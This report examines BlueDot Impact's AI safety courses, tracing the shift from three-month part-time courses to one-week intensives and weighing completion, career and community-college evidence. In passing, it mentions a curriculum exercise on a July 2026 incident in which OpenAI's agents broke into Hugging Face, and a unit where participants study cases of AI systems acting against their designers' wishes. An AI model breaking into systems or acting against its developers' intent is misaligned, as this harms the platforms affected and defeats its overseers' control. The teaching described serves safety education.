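# BlueDot Impact's one-week intensive AI safety courses

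## The part-time courses and their results, 2022 to 2024

BlueDot Impact is a London-based nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Participants apply for a place, read and write on their own, and meet in small groups to discuss the material with someone who knows the field. BlueDot says on its *Technical AI Safety* course page that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. Until late 2024, its courses were only part-time and took up to three months. Since 2025 it has offered an intensive format, which takes about five hours a day for roughly a working week, alongside a part-time version with the same content.

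### From a reading group to an organisation

The courses began as a fix for a struggling reading group, as BlueDot co-founder Jamie Bernardi recounts in *How educational courses help build fields*. The group met in Cambridge to discuss technical papers on AI safety. Newcomers couldn't follow and didn't come back, while the regulars kept explaining the same basic ideas. Dewi Erwan, later Bernardi's co-founder, worked out a beginners' curriculum with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at the university. When the pandemic came, Erwan opened applications online, and 230 people from around the world applied for the second round. The course took the name AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

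BlueDot Impact's founders set it up in August 2022 to work only on courses. Their founding announcement said its purpose was to get more people to work on some of the world's most pressing problems "in an informed way". So the courses were always meant to change people's careers, and BlueDot chose its audience accordingly. In May 2024, *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses* invited people who were willing to start an organisation or switch jobs, and discouraged anyone who couldn't spare five hours a week.

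In its report on 2023, BlueDot Impact explained that all its courses took about five hours a week for two to three months because it expected the most ambitious and skilled people to "already be in time-intensive roles". This explains how a part-time schedule could let more of them attend, but not whether people learn more or finish more often at that pace.

### How a part-time course worked

BlueDot wrote most about its 2024 AI Alignment course (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). Applicants answered a few open questions about themselves and their plans. In *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Adam Jones (2024) describes reading over a thousand applications for the March round. An AI system scored them, but a human made every decision.

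Successful applicants then entered the hours when they were free, and software sorted them into cohorts of about eight people who took the whole course together. The software looked for people with similar knowledge and added a facilitator who knew more than they did, according to BlueDot Impact's *How flexible is my time commitment on BlueDot courses*. Facilitators trained for two weeks beforehand, mostly in how to run a discussion, according to BlueDot Impact's *Why facilitate?*. Anyone who couldn't make their usual slot could join a different cohort that week. Participants often asked to switch. Jones counted 1,052 requests in the March round, and staff had to handle 15% of them by hand.

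After an icebreaker, the cohort took one unit a week, which BlueDot called a "session" at the time. Participants first spent two to three hours on readings and written exercises, then met on a video call for an hour and fifty minutes. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* gives facilitators a timetable for each call. In the first unit, the cohort spent 15 minutes on questions from the reading and half an hour on what past software failures might imply for AI, which they wrote about alone, then discussed in pairs and as a group. After a short break, they spent 45 minutes role-playing a scenario in which only they knew that a secretive company was about to release a very powerful AI system in 24 hours, and they had to decide what to do. They spent the last 15 minutes writing down and sharing takeaways.

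The second unit used a different exercise, which participants often named as a favourite. Each participant had researched a case of an AI system doing something its designers didn't want, and taught it to a partner without notes. Some of the partners then had to explain the case to everyone else, which made it awkward to turn up unprepared.

The March course had seven such units and the June course had eight. A project of about four weeks followed. BlueDot Impact's *Alignment project guidance* asked for at least four hours of work a week, a short weekly check-in, and a public result such as a piece of research, a blog post or a video. Judges scored the results. Eight units nominally took about 32 to 40 hours and the project about 20 more, but the real total was probably higher. The machine learning researcher who blogged about the course in *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* needed much longer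 than the stated two to three hours for the weekly reading, and other participants told BlueDot the same.

### Attendance and projects in 2024

BlueDot wanted to know whether its graduates went on to do useful work, but couldn't easily find out. Jones (2024) points out in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that even with perfect information about graduates, the effects take years to appear, because many people need further training first. So BlueDot used discussion attendance, project submission and project quality as proxies. The figures below for earlier courses come from Jones (2024), *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*.

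| Course | Attended the last taught discussion | Submitted a project | Submissions judged high-quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment, early 2023 | 44% (estimate) | 17% | not given |
| Pandemics, October 2023 | 62% | 25% | not given |
| AI Alignment, March 2024 | 74% | 36% | 42% |
| AI Alignment, June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 56% |

The first two columns of figures are shares of participants, and the last is a share of the projects they submitted.

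Jones's summary of the June course describes the fall in attendance differently, reporting that 67% of participants attended session 8, down from 71% in March. It's hard to see where the 71% comes from, since in March 74% attended session 7, the last taught session, and 54% attended session 8, the first project meeting. Comparing the last taught discussion in each course gives a fall of seven points, while Jones reports four.

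Jones guessed that the June course lost people because it was a week longer. BlueDot had added a unit on robustness, unlearning and control, partly because participants had asked for these topics and partly to match the length of its other courses, according to its *June 2024 alignment course updates*. The guess is reasonable, but the March figures give it little support. Attendance in the March course fell only from 75% to 74% between units 6 and 7, which Jones cited at the time as a sign that one unit more or less made little difference. At that rate, an extra week would explain one point of the fall. The June course also ran through the northern summer and recruited with different advertisements, and two rounds are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

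The gains in projects were larger. Half of the June participants submitted one, up from 36% in March, and the share of submissions that judges rated high-quality rose from 42% to 56%. Overall, 28% of June participants produced a high-quality project, compared with 15% in March. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, defines a high-quality project as well-communicated, novel work that should be useful to others and bears directly on AI safety.

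Jones tentatively credits changes to the project phase. In March, BlueDot reshuffled the cohorts before the projects began, which participants disliked. In June, it kept the cohorts together and supplied templates, example projects and weekly goals. This explanation sounds right, but the rise in quality may partly reflect a change of judges. June was the first round in which BlueDot formally hired judges, having previously relied on staff, facilitators and contacts.

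In an experiment reported in *Is proposal feedback helpful*, BlueDot staff commented on a random half of the June participants' project proposals and left the other half to the cohorts and facilitators. The comments didn't help. Participants submitted 78% of the projects that had received staff comments and 85% of those that hadn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. About four in five proposals led to a finished project, but only half of all participants submitted one, so most of those who didn't had probably never proposed one.

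The format mostly suited the busy people it was designed for. In the March course, professionals had the best attendance of any group, averaging 7.6 discussions and 1.8 absences, while undergraduates averaged 5.9 discussions and 3.2 absences. Jones suspects that working people have steadier timetables, but also suggests a selection effect, since a professional who signs up for an online course may be more serious about it than the average student. The project phase suited them less well. The applicants whom BlueDot had rated highest were often the busiest, and they were about as likely as anyone else to submit a high-quality project (14% against 12%). Some of them felt no need to do a project because their jobs already involved similar work.

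All of this makes it hard to quote a single completion rate for the part-time format. Bernardi, from memory, puts the share of people who came to all eight discussions at 75% to 80%. The similar figure of 74% for March 2024 is a much looser measure, because it counts everyone who attended the last taught discussion. Only about 30% of participants in that round missed at most one discussion, though this count treats a missed slot as an absence even if the participant made it up with another cohort. If completing the course means submitting a project, the rate was 36%.

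### What became of the 2022 participants

In May 2024, BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reported that the share of 2022 participants working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37% in about two years.

BlueDot received 450 applications for the 2022 course and made 342 offers. Staff judged from the application forms and CVs that 18 of the people offered places already worked on AI safety. Two years later, they searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs that each person was working on AI safety, and in January 2024 they also sent out a survey. They found 123 people working on AI safety more or less full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, but 123 is 36% of 342. The denominator is everyone who received an offer, including any who dropped out or never started. BlueDot kept no reliable attendance records in 2022, so it couldn't limit the count to people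 who finished.

The career changes are probably real, but the course may not have caused many of them. Of the 105 people who had moved into the field, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to do so. Based on their survey answers, BlueDot believes the course got them there sooner and made them better at their jobs. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot judged that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course, though its write-up later counts all 20. If all 20 count, then at BlueDot's stated cost of about £440 per student, the course spent roughly £7,500 for each person it brought into the field. That could still be good value, but 20 people is far fewer than the rise from 5% to 37% suggests.

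The results lack a comparison group. The field grew quickly over those two years, ChatGPT came out in the middle of them, and BlueDot notes that graduates now had far more openings. Some keen applicants would have found jobs anyway. The 108 people who applied in 2022 and received no offer would have made an obvious, if imperfect, comparison, but BlueDot doesn't report what happened to them. Jones looked up a few applicants rejected for a later course, in March 2024, and some appeared to be seriously trying to get into AI safety or to have already done so. Bernardi acknowledges that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so its organisers never learn what they would have done without it.

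### BlueDot's diagnosis in autumn 2024

By September 2024 BlueDot had come to see the length of its courses as a problem. That month it interviewed participants from the June round. BlueDot Impact's *Alignment participant user interviews* reports that almost all of them were very busy, and that most named learning in a group as a reason they had kept going. They did the reading partly because they felt obliged to their cohort or to BlueDot's staff. Many were anxious about the project. BlueDot also invited people who had dropped out, but none replied, so it still had to guess why they had left.

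Three days after publishing the interviews, BlueDot Impact set out its guesses in its *Modular AI safety courses proposal*. The longer a course runs, the more likely it is that something in a participant's life gets in the way. A long commitment also puts people off applying, as does a wait of up to three months for the next round, by which time their enthusiasm may have faded. People who have to defer face the same wait. The alignment course and its sister course on AI governance also shared almost two-thirds of their material, so the many people who took both repeated a lot of it.

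BlueDot proposed splitting the courses into shorter parts. Anyone would be able to start a self-paced, five-unit introduction at any time, without applying. Shorter courses with facilitators would follow, with about four weeks of core content, and the project would become a separate course. BlueDot labelled this "a proposal, not a plan", and some of the evidence for it was weak. For example, BlueDot based its claim about long commitments partly on the unspecified experience of other groups that had run the courses and found that two short courses attracted more people than one long one.

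Splitting a course also raises its completion rate almost automatically. Someone who would have left a twelve-week course in week six can now finish a four-week one, skip the next, and count as having completed a course, despite studying no more than before. BlueDot saw part of this risk and warned that fewer people might go on from the core courses to a project.

The proposal shortened the courses, but participants in the facilitated ones would still cover one unit a week alongside a job. BlueDot suggested packing the work into a few days only for the projects, where a hackathon or an "intensive writing week" could replace the usual month.

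## From five-day trials to the intensive week, December 2024 to 2026

Less than three months after proposing to split up its courses, BlueDot taught an entire course in five days. Intro to Transformative AI ran from 2 to 6 December 2024, and the Alignment Fast-Track followed from 9 to 13 December. (Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.)

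### The five-day trials

Dewi Erwan announced the Fast-Track with 20 places for people who already had machine learning skills, and warned that BlueDot was experimenting with the format and might not run it again. The introductory course also had 20 places and took three hours a day, according to BlueDot Impact's *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*.

The two courses roughly matched the proposal's split between an introduction and a core course, and BlueDot expected Fast-Track applicants to know the introductory material. In September, however, it had wanted the introduction to be self-paced. It had considered adding facilitators but leaned against it, because live groups would limit the number of participants and force it to select applicants. In December it kept the groups, facilitators and applications, and shortened the schedule.

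BlueDot ran these courses under the name AI Safety Fundamentals, whose *AI Alignment Fast-Track* gives the daily timetable. Each day, participants studied alone for two hours, then joined a 90-minute video call with a facilitator and about five other people. Over five days that adds up to 17.5 hours, a little more than the advertised 15. BlueDot told applicants they could fit this around full-time work or study, and offered evening and weekend calls.

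The wait to start a course fell even more sharply than the workload. BlueDot scheduled a round of the Fast-Track every week from 6 January to 28 February 2025, instead of about every three months. Applications closed on Thursday, BlueDot made its decisions by Friday, and the course started the following Monday. To earn a certificate, participants had to attend all five discussions and complete the required readings and exercises, but they didn't have to do a project.

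BlueDot put the cost of the Fast-Track at roughly £600 per participant, more than the £440 it gave for the much longer 2022 course. But it quoted the same £600 for a different five-day course in March, so the figure is probably a rough average and not the Fast-Track's measured cost.

Two more BlueDot Impact courses used the same format. The *AI Governance Fast-Track* also had 20 places per round and took applications on a rolling basis. The *Economics of Transformative AI Fast-Track* was for working or graduate economists and required no technical background.

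The Alignment Fast-Track held its final round in the last week of February 2025. BlueDot gave no reason on the course page for ending it, and invited people to register their interest in future rounds. The following Monday, BlueDot began the first of four weekly rounds of its *Writing Intensive*, which closely resembled the "intensive writing week" in the September proposal. Participants took about 15 hours over five days to turn something they had learned on an earlier course into a published article. They workshopped drafts in small groups led by an experienced writer, and an AI safety expert gave feedback to anyone who submitted on time.

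### The 2025 redesign

Also in December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even experts. In a 2025 post about its plans, BlueDot Impact said that o3 had convinced its staff that AI progress wasn't going to slow down, and that they then closely reviewed their courses and found them too narrow for what was coming.

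Staff read published work on AI safety strategy and interviewed more than 50 experts. They asked how soon AI might pose major risks, how much it would cost to keep such systems under control, and how fast the most advanced capabilities would reach bad actors. They also asked whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. The suggested strategies conflicted. Those addressing bad actors tended towards central government control over who trains and deploys AI, while those addressing concentrated power tended towards decentralised training and a more resilient society.

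BlueDot settled on defence in depth, the engineering principle of stacking several independent safeguards so that the others still hold when one fails. A nuclear reactor, for example, has a containment vessel as well as backup cooling. For AI, BlueDot named five layers:

- prevent the training of dangerous models
- detect dangerous capabilities and actions
- constrain what dangerous systems can do
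- withstand the attacks that get through
- adapt society to advanced AI

BlueDot wanted to train people for every layer, from treaty negotiators to biosecurity experts, and planned its new courses on three levels. A two-hour introduction, The Future of AI, was open to everyone. The second level had four foundational courses: AGI Strategy, AI Governance, Defensive Engineering and Technical AI Safety. Advanced programmes on specific problems would follow. BlueDot used the word "intensive" only for the advanced programmes and gave no timetable for the foundational courses. In the post, it explained why it wanted new courses but gave no reason for taking one in a week.

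AGI Strategy opened first, in autumn 2025, and its second round started on 27 October. BlueDot then had a staff of five, according to its *Startup studio*, and launched the course alongside a $1 million fund for new projects. Technical AI Safety opened the same autumn. One participant's page about the course describes six weeks of study in 2025, so the part-time version was available from the first year. BlueDot doesn't give a date for its first online intensive, but by March 2026 it was advertising both intensive and part-time versions of the governance course. BlueDot's 2026 course list has a 30-hour biosecurity course instead of Defensive Engineering.

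### A day on the intensive

Participants in the intensive version of AGI Strategy do one unit a day for five days. According to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* page, each day includes three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour Zoom discussion with about eight peers and a facilitator. The discussions have no fixed time, and as in 2024, BlueDot tries to match applicants with a group that fits their schedule. The part-time version has the same units and discussions, one a week for five weeks.

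| Course | Pace | Hours per unit | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment, June 2024 | 8 weeks, then a project of about 4 weeks | 4 to 5 | 32 to 40, plus about 20 for the project |
| Alignment Fast-Track, 2024–25 | 5 days | 3.5 | about 15 as advertised |
| AGI Strategy | 5 days or 5 weeks | 5 | 25 |
| Technical AI Safety | 6 days or 6 weeks | about 5 | 30 |
| Frontier AI Governance | 6 days or 6 weeks | 6 to 7 | about 40 |

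A day of the intensive is about as much work as a week of the 2024 course. The trials had cut each unit to three and a half hours so that people could do it after work. The intensive restored the longer units but still covers one a day. This makes it very hard to combine with a job, since someone who works eight hours a day would have to study for another five. BlueDot therefore recommends the intensive to people who can clear a week, and the part-time version to those with other commitments.

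The first unit of BlueDot Impact's current *AGI Strategy* curriculum covers the race to build AGI and includes an exercise on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants then study what drives AI progress, how advanced AI could cause harm, and proposed strategies for the transition to AGI. In the last unit they choose a problem, study it in depth and make a plan for contributing.

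The reading fits the allotted time only if participants skip some of it. An earlier version of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* curriculum listed 2 hours 55 minutes of preparation for the second unit. The third unit had an hour and a half of core material and four optional topics, which took between 45 minutes and 1 hour 25 minutes each. Preparation therefore took at most 2 hours 55 minutes with one topic and almost six hours with all four. Part-time participants could spread that over a week, but intensive participants would have to finish it before that day's discussion.

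AGI Strategy covers similar material to the old five-day introduction but is 10 hours longer. The closest successor to the Alignment Fast-Track is Technical AI Safety, whose topics include training methods for alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), safety evaluations and ways to control models that might be misaligned. BlueDot strongly recommends taking AGI Strategy first.

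The new courses also dropped the project phase. Graduates of Technical AI Safety can apply for a separate Project Sprint, which takes about 30 hours and includes weekly mentoring from an expert. Participants in the January 2026 sprint worked on their projects for five weeks. Someone who takes AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety and the sprint studies for about 85 hours, compared with 52 to 60 on the June 2024 alignment course. The two taught courses take 11 days at the intensive pace. BlueDot has in effect carried out much of its 2024 proposal, with a shared introduction, shorter core courses and a separate, optional project.

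### BlueDot's stated reasons

BlueDot doesn't appear to have published any announcement or defence of the intensive week. No title in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), which covers the early part of the year, is about it, and nor is any post that BlueDot Impact lists from April to November. The closest is a guide by BlueDot's Li-Lian Ang, dated 26 April 2026, to who should take AGI Strategy, but it doesn't discuss the choice of pace. However, BlueDot has given reasons for related decisions, and these concern completion, speed and what participants do afterwards.

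BlueDot's proposal of 16 September 2024 is still its clearest statement of why shorter courses should improve completion. It argued that the longer a course runs, the more likely other events in participants' lives are to interrupt it. Hypothetically, if 3% of the remaining participants had to leave each week because of illness, work or family, about 69% would remain after twelve weeks, 86% after five and 97% after one. By this reasoning, a one-week course would have an even greater advantage than the four-week courses BlueDot was proposing.

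Daily units would reduce dropout only if people leave because of events outside the course. If they leave because the material is hard or boring, they may do so after the same number of units whether a unit takes a day or a week. BlueDot noted that fewer people remain as its courses go on, which fits either explanation. An intensive also leaves less room for absence, since a participant who is ill for one day misses a fifth of AGI Strategy. BlueDot didn't discuss any of this in the proposal, because it wasn't proposing daily units for its taught courses.

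The proposal's complaint about long waits led to a separate change, monthly courses, which BlueDot Impact's timeline dates to 2025. In 2024 it had expected monthly rounds to need much better internal systems. On 5 April 2026 it was still telling applicants that AGI Strategy ran every month. Monthly rounds shorten the wait for part-time participants too, so the wait isn't a reason to finish a course in a week.

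BlueDot promoted speed most openly in its 2024 and 2025 trials. It promised that the Alignment Fast-Track would "accelerate your understanding", and pitched the economics course to people who enjoy "rapid, focused immersion". It came closest to arguing for speed in *Intro to Transformative AI*, which cited the unprecedented speed of AI's development and a growing need for capable people to shape it. The 2025 post on the redesign also started from the pace of AI, but concluded that the courses should cover more, not that people should finish them sooner.

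On its 2026 AGI Strategy page, BlueDot says the intensive is for people who "want to move fast". That is a reason for a participant to choose it, but BlueDot doesn't go on to argue that AI safety needs people to move fast. The intensive shortens AGI Strategy by four weeks and Technical AI Safety by five. This makes little difference to the many graduates who, as Jones pointed out in 2024, need further training before they can work in the field.

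BlueDot became more explicit in 2025 about steering people into particular work. In its post on the redesign, it asked its new specialists to find gaps in their field, recruit people who could fill them, train those people and place them in jobs. BlueDot says on its Technical AI Safety page that staff look for promising participants during the course and introduce them to hiring managers. In both of its April 2026 applicant guides, BlueDot told people to ask themselves whether they would act on the course within six months. All of this applies equally to the part-time version, and BlueDot writes that both versions "end in the same place". It hasn't claimed that a week of intensive study leads to more career changes than five weeks of part-time study.

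### What BlueDot offered in 2026

BlueDot generally moved from courses of about three months to courses of five or six units. In 2026, participants could take most of its courses either part-time or in a single week, so the intensive format did not replace part-time study.

The governance course has since grown from a listed 25 hours, the same as AGI Strategy, to about 40 hours over six units, according to BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*. Each unit has four to five hours of reading and exercises before a two-hour discussion, so the intensive version is a working week spread over six days. In April 2026 applicants needed AGI Strategy or an equivalent background, but they no longer need to have taken a BlueDot course.

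"Full-time" is a fair description of the governance intensive, but less so of AGI Strategy, which at 25 hours is well short of a normal working week. BlueDot Impact calls its online courses "intensive" and, on its *Programs* page, reserves "full-time" for in-person programmes that last a week or more. Those programmes have a separate history.

They began in autumn 2025, when BlueDot invited seven people to its London office for what it had advertised as an enhanced, in-person version of AGI Strategy. On the first day, staff decided to run something closer to a startup incubator and set a goal of finding at least one pair of co-founders. By Wednesday, the participants had moved on to exploring problems in depth, working in pairs and developing pitches. BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot incubator v1* reports that the group produced six documents setting out problems and possible solutions, but that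 some participants felt whiplash because they had signed up for a course, and that staff could tell on day one that nobody there was going to start an organisation together. BlueDot credited the in-person setting with better exchanges of ideas and more unexpected collaboration. It didn't compare the week with an online intensive, so it's hard to tell how much of this came from meeting in person rather than from having five free days.

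One participant's startup, Exona, which prices the risks of AI models, received a £50,000 grant, according to BlueDot Impact's *Announcing incubator week v2*. BlueDot scheduled two more incubator weeks for November and December 2025 and planned to fill them mainly with the most entrepreneurial people from its online courses. The argument for these weeks was that AI safety had more interested people than existing organisations could absorb, so new ones were needed. Incubator Week has since moved to San Francisco and offers up to $200,000 in funding. Applicants now bring a friend as a possible co-founder, which should help with the problem the first group had in matching co-founders.

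BlueDot also tried a shorter residential format, *Context Week*, which brought 24 people to Berkeley from 31 August to 3 September 2026. Some were new to AI safety and others already worked on it. They read primary sources, argued positions staff assigned them, and drafted memos about their career options. BlueDot called the week an experiment and now lists it as concluded.

The Deep Field Fellowship is the longest of the in-person programmes and is for people who have already decided to work full-time on making AI go well. Its next round runs in San Francisco from 1 February to 26 March 2027, and BlueDot pays for flights, housing and food. The fellowship lasts eight weeks, the same as the taught part of the June 2024 alignment course, but fellows will take part full-time.

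## Whether the intensive week worked

BlueDot doesn't appear to have published a completion rate for its five-day trials or the intensive courses that followed. It also hasn't compared the careers of intensive and part-time students. Its one recent career figure, that 25% of graduates get impactful roles within six months, doesn't distinguish between the formats. The remaining evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from colleges that teach their usual material in less time.

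### Completion

BlueDot shortened its courses and also let people take the units on consecutive days. The effects of these two changes are easy to confuse, so the table below separates them using invented numbers. In one column, 4% of the remaining participants drop out each calendar week. In the other, 4% drop out at each unit, however long the unit takes. For simplicity, the twelve-week course has twelve units.

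| Course | Finish if 4% leave each week | Finish if 4% leave at each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve units in twelve weeks | 61% | 61% |
| Five units in five weeks | 82% | 82% |
| Five units in five days | 96% | 82% |

Cutting the course to five weeks raises completion by 21 points in either case, without anyone having to study faster. Taking it in five days adds as many as 14 more points, depending on why people leave, but it could lower completion if tired participants fall behind and give up. With these numbers, the intensive has a higher completion rate than the five-week version only if it loses fewer than 4% of its participants a day.

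Even a very high completion rate for the intensive wouldn't tell us much when compared with the 67% who attended the last taught discussion in June 2024. The fair comparison is with the part-time version of the same course. BlueDot Impact probably has the numbers, since it has an attendance policy and issues certificates.

There is a little evidence that people tend to leave online courses early. *Evidence-led course design* (Vladimirova, 2026) describes an audit of sixteen of the University of London's most popular open online courses, in which participation fell sharply right after the first few items. Anyone can join such courses, so many of the early leavers were probably just browsing, and BlueDot's application process should screen out most such people. But BlueDot's March 2024 course also lost only one point of attendance between its last two taught units, so most of its losses came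 earlier. If illness and busy jobs were the main cause, people should have left at a steadier rate. This is only one course, but it suggests that compression would help less than the 96% in the table implies.

A community organiser tried a format similar to BlueDot's for an introductory programme on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They fitted the first four sessions of an eight-week programme into one week. Attendance seemed somewhat better than in the weekly version, but less reliable. When something unexpected came up, people were more likely to drop out of the programme, whereas weekly participants might have missed only one session. The organiser suggested leaving Wednesday free so that people could catch up, but BlueDot's courses run on consecutive days.

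The four-day programme cost far less than a retreat. It attracted 25 applicants, eight of whom stood out, while a four-week version attracted 18, six of whom stood out, or about a third in both cases. The cost per applicant was also similar, at roughly $23 and $26. These numbers are too small to show which format is better, and the organiser didn't put much weight on them.

### Evidence from community colleges

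Much larger studies come from American community colleges, many of which now teach some 16-week courses in about half the time. *Fast, Flexible Paths for Students* (Linden, 2026) compares three of these studies: one by Kurlaender, Linden and Carrell in California, one by Matheny and colleagues in Tennessee, and one by Li and Xu in Virginia. Students weren't randomly assigned to a format, so the researchers adjusted for differences between students, courses, colleges and instructors. In Tennessee and Virginia, they also compared each student's results across short and full-length courses, so lasting differences between students can't explain the findings. But students may still have chosen the short format for courses they expected to find easy.

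| State | Course enrolments | Length of a short course | Change in pass rate, in person | Change in pass rate, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2.7 million | under 9 weeks | +2.2 points | −1.7 points |
| Virginia | 448,000 | under 11 weeks | +2.8 points | −1.9 points (not statistically significant) |
| Tennessee | 3.1 million | 6 to 8 weeks | +5.0 points, all formats combined | – |

In Tennessee, short courses also reduced withdrawals by 3.2 points, which is the closest of these results to a completion rate.

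The online results are discouraging for BlueDot, which teaches its intensive over Zoom. Linden suggests that the official length of a course may matter less online because students often work at their own pace. Linden's other possible explanation is that short courses help because students travel to campus for fewer weeks, which makes no difference to someone studying at home. BlueDot's participants don't travel, but they do have to attend live discussions at set times, for one week in the intensive instead of five. If fixed appointments are what wear people down, BlueDot could get some of the benefit that the colleges saw in person.

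The experience of Barstow Community College in California gives some support to BlueDot's argument. Its president, Eva Bagg, told Linden that many online students had withdrawn from 18-week courses because the courses felt too long. The college moved to nine-week sessions, which Bagg says leave less time for events in students' lives to disrupt their studies. Bagg gave no completion figures, though, and named the faster pace as the main drawback.

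It's hard to say how much of this applies to BlueDot. Community college students need the credits, so they have a strong reason to stay. BlueDot's participants can leave a free course without penalty, but they also had to apply for it and show some commitment. Many of them are working professionals, and the gains in Virginia were only 1.7 points for students aged 25 or over, compared with 3.3 for younger ones. Halving a semester is also a much smaller change than fitting five weeks into five days. The college results make it plausible that compression helps some people finish, but a gain as large as 14 points would be surprising.

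### Learning and remembering

People generally remember material better when they spread out their study, so students might remember less from a five-day course. But spacing helps most when people return to the same material several times. Like the intensive course, the part-time version of AGI Strategy covers each topic in a single unit, so its longer schedule may help less than one would expect.

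There is little direct evidence on whether the intensive week worked. *Too Much Learning and Teaching?*, Ársælsson's review for Duke Kunshan University, cites one study in which students from compressed and traditional courses retained about the same amount up to 12 months later. In Virginia, students who took a short course in person were 3.6 percentage points more likely to take and pass another course in the same field, while those who took one online were 1.6 points less likely.

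Ársælsson finds more studies that favour intensive teaching than oppose it, and some report large benefits. When Goode and colleagues matched students who had taken both kinds of course, pass rates were often about 15 points higher in the compressed ones. In another case, where the same teachers taught both versions, students did about 10 points better in the compressed one. But universities that switch to intensive teaching usually also redesign their courses and retrain their staff, and few studies separate the effects of these changes from those of the schedule. The two-to-five-point gains in the community colleges are probably a better guide to the effect of a shorter schedule alone.

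The usual explanation for these gains is focus. A university student on a compressed timetable takes one or two subjects at a time instead of four. BlueDot's participants get the same benefit only if they keep the week free of other commitments. Someone who fits the intensive around a job has less focus than a part-time participant.

Students who prefer longer courses often complain that compressed ones leave no time to absorb the material. The organiser of the four-day programme had a similar worry about unusual ideas that people might act on. This seems like a serious concern for AGI Strategy, because participants on the intensive plan how to contribute just four days after their first unit. But nobody has to carry out the plan right away, and people who want longer to think can take the same course over five weeks.

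Participants have written favourably about the new courses. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer writes that the interpretability unit changed what they were working on. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, someone working on science and innovation in Nigeria praises the course for treating AGI as a problem of strategy as well as technology. Both accounts are good signs for the curriculum, but first-hand descriptions of the intensive pace are hard to find.

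Even very positive feedback from participants would be weak evidence of learning. Ársælsson concludes in a review that students are poor judges of how much they learn under different kinds of teaching. Management students in India felt more engaged and focused on compressed courses but said they learned more on traditional ones.

### Speed

People finish the intensive sooner, but BlueDot hasn't published anything on whether they also start work sooner. Its 25% figure can't show this, because the six months begin when a participant completes the course. If two people start AGI Strategy on the same day, one on each version, and both find a job in week 29, only the part-time participant's job counts. That participant finished in week 5 and has until week 31, while the intensive participant finished in week 1 and had only until week 27. Counting from the start of the course would give them both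 the same deadline.

Speeding up people's entry into a field can be reason enough to run a programme, even if they would have entered it eventually. Ryan Kidd argues this for MATS, his research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. In its alumni survey, 10% said the fellowship had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. BlueDot's intensive saves four or five weeks per course, which helps only if the participant can use that time.

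Whether participants can start work sooner depends on the job market. Weronika Żurek estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows will graduate from AI safety research programmes in 2026, and thinks the field is mainly short of senior mentors, experienced operators and grantmakers. A junior researcher who starts looking for work a month earlier may not be hired any sooner. The time saved is worth more to an experienced manager who could start a senior job right away. Such people often can't clear a whole week, though some may find it easier to take a week's leave than to keep five weeks of evenings free.

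### The 25% claim

BlueDot Impact says on its homepage that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes that train people for AI safety, Thomas-Walters (2026) criticises BlueDot for not saying what counts as an impactful role, how many graduates the figure is based on, or what method it used. It's unclear, for instance, whether BlueDot counts someone who already worked in AI safety and changed jobs.

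BlueDot measures the share of graduates who find roles, which can mislead when comparing formats because it leaves out everyone who dropped out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people start each version of a course. On the part-time version, 60 finish and 15 of them find roles, which is 25% of graduates. On the intensive, 90 finish and 18 of them find roles, which is 20% of graduates. The intensive looks worse by BlueDot's measure even though it got more people into roles.

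BlueDot's totals don't help identify the denominator. BlueDot says in a summary of its work that it has trained "over 5,000 professionals". Its homepage listed over 6,000 alumni in March 2026, and Ang (2026) described a community of more than 8,000 that April in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*. The homepage now lists more than 10,000 alumni. These totals may all be right, because BlueDot has grown and professionals, alumni and community members aren't necessarily the same people. But BlueDot was already advertising the same 25% in March, so either the rate held steady while the number of alumni rose by about two-thirds, or BlueDot hasn't updated it.

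The 25% also can't apply to all 10,000 alumni if it counts only people working full-time on making AI go well. A quarter of the alumni would be 2,500 people, and in an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact, Dewi Erwan estimated that two to three thousand people do this work. BlueDot's alumni would then make up nearly the whole field. More likely, the figure comes from a smaller group of graduates, or BlueDot counts a much wider range of jobs, possibly including some in biosecurity, which it also teaches.

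If the figure comes from a survey, people with good news were probably more likely to answer. Only two of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited publish a response rate, and none publishes a comparison group.

Kidd replied that the funder Coefficient Giving has done several detailed but unpublished evaluations of MATS, and has probably done the same for its other large grantees. BlueDot and its funders may therefore know more than they have made public. That would be reassuring about the funding, but it doesn't help an applicant choose between a week and five weeks.

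### Who takes the intensive

Even separate figures for the two formats could mislead, because different people take each format, partly because of BlueDot's admissions decisions. In March 2025, BlueDot accepted about 60–70% of applicants to its five-day introduction, 47% to the twelve-week governance course and 28% to the twelve-week alignment course. If it picked stronger candidates for the longer courses, graduates of those courses would do better even if both formats were equally effective. The acceptance rates don't show whether it did, since they also depend on who applies and how many places there are.

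BlueDot's choice of participants may also explain much of the 25%. Ang writes that BlueDot rejects more than half of the applicants to AGI Strategy and looks for people who are already taking action, such as applying for roles or building things. People who are already applying for jobs are more likely than others to get one within six months. One participant who blogged about an earlier BlueDot course had already left their job, hoping to find work in AI safety.

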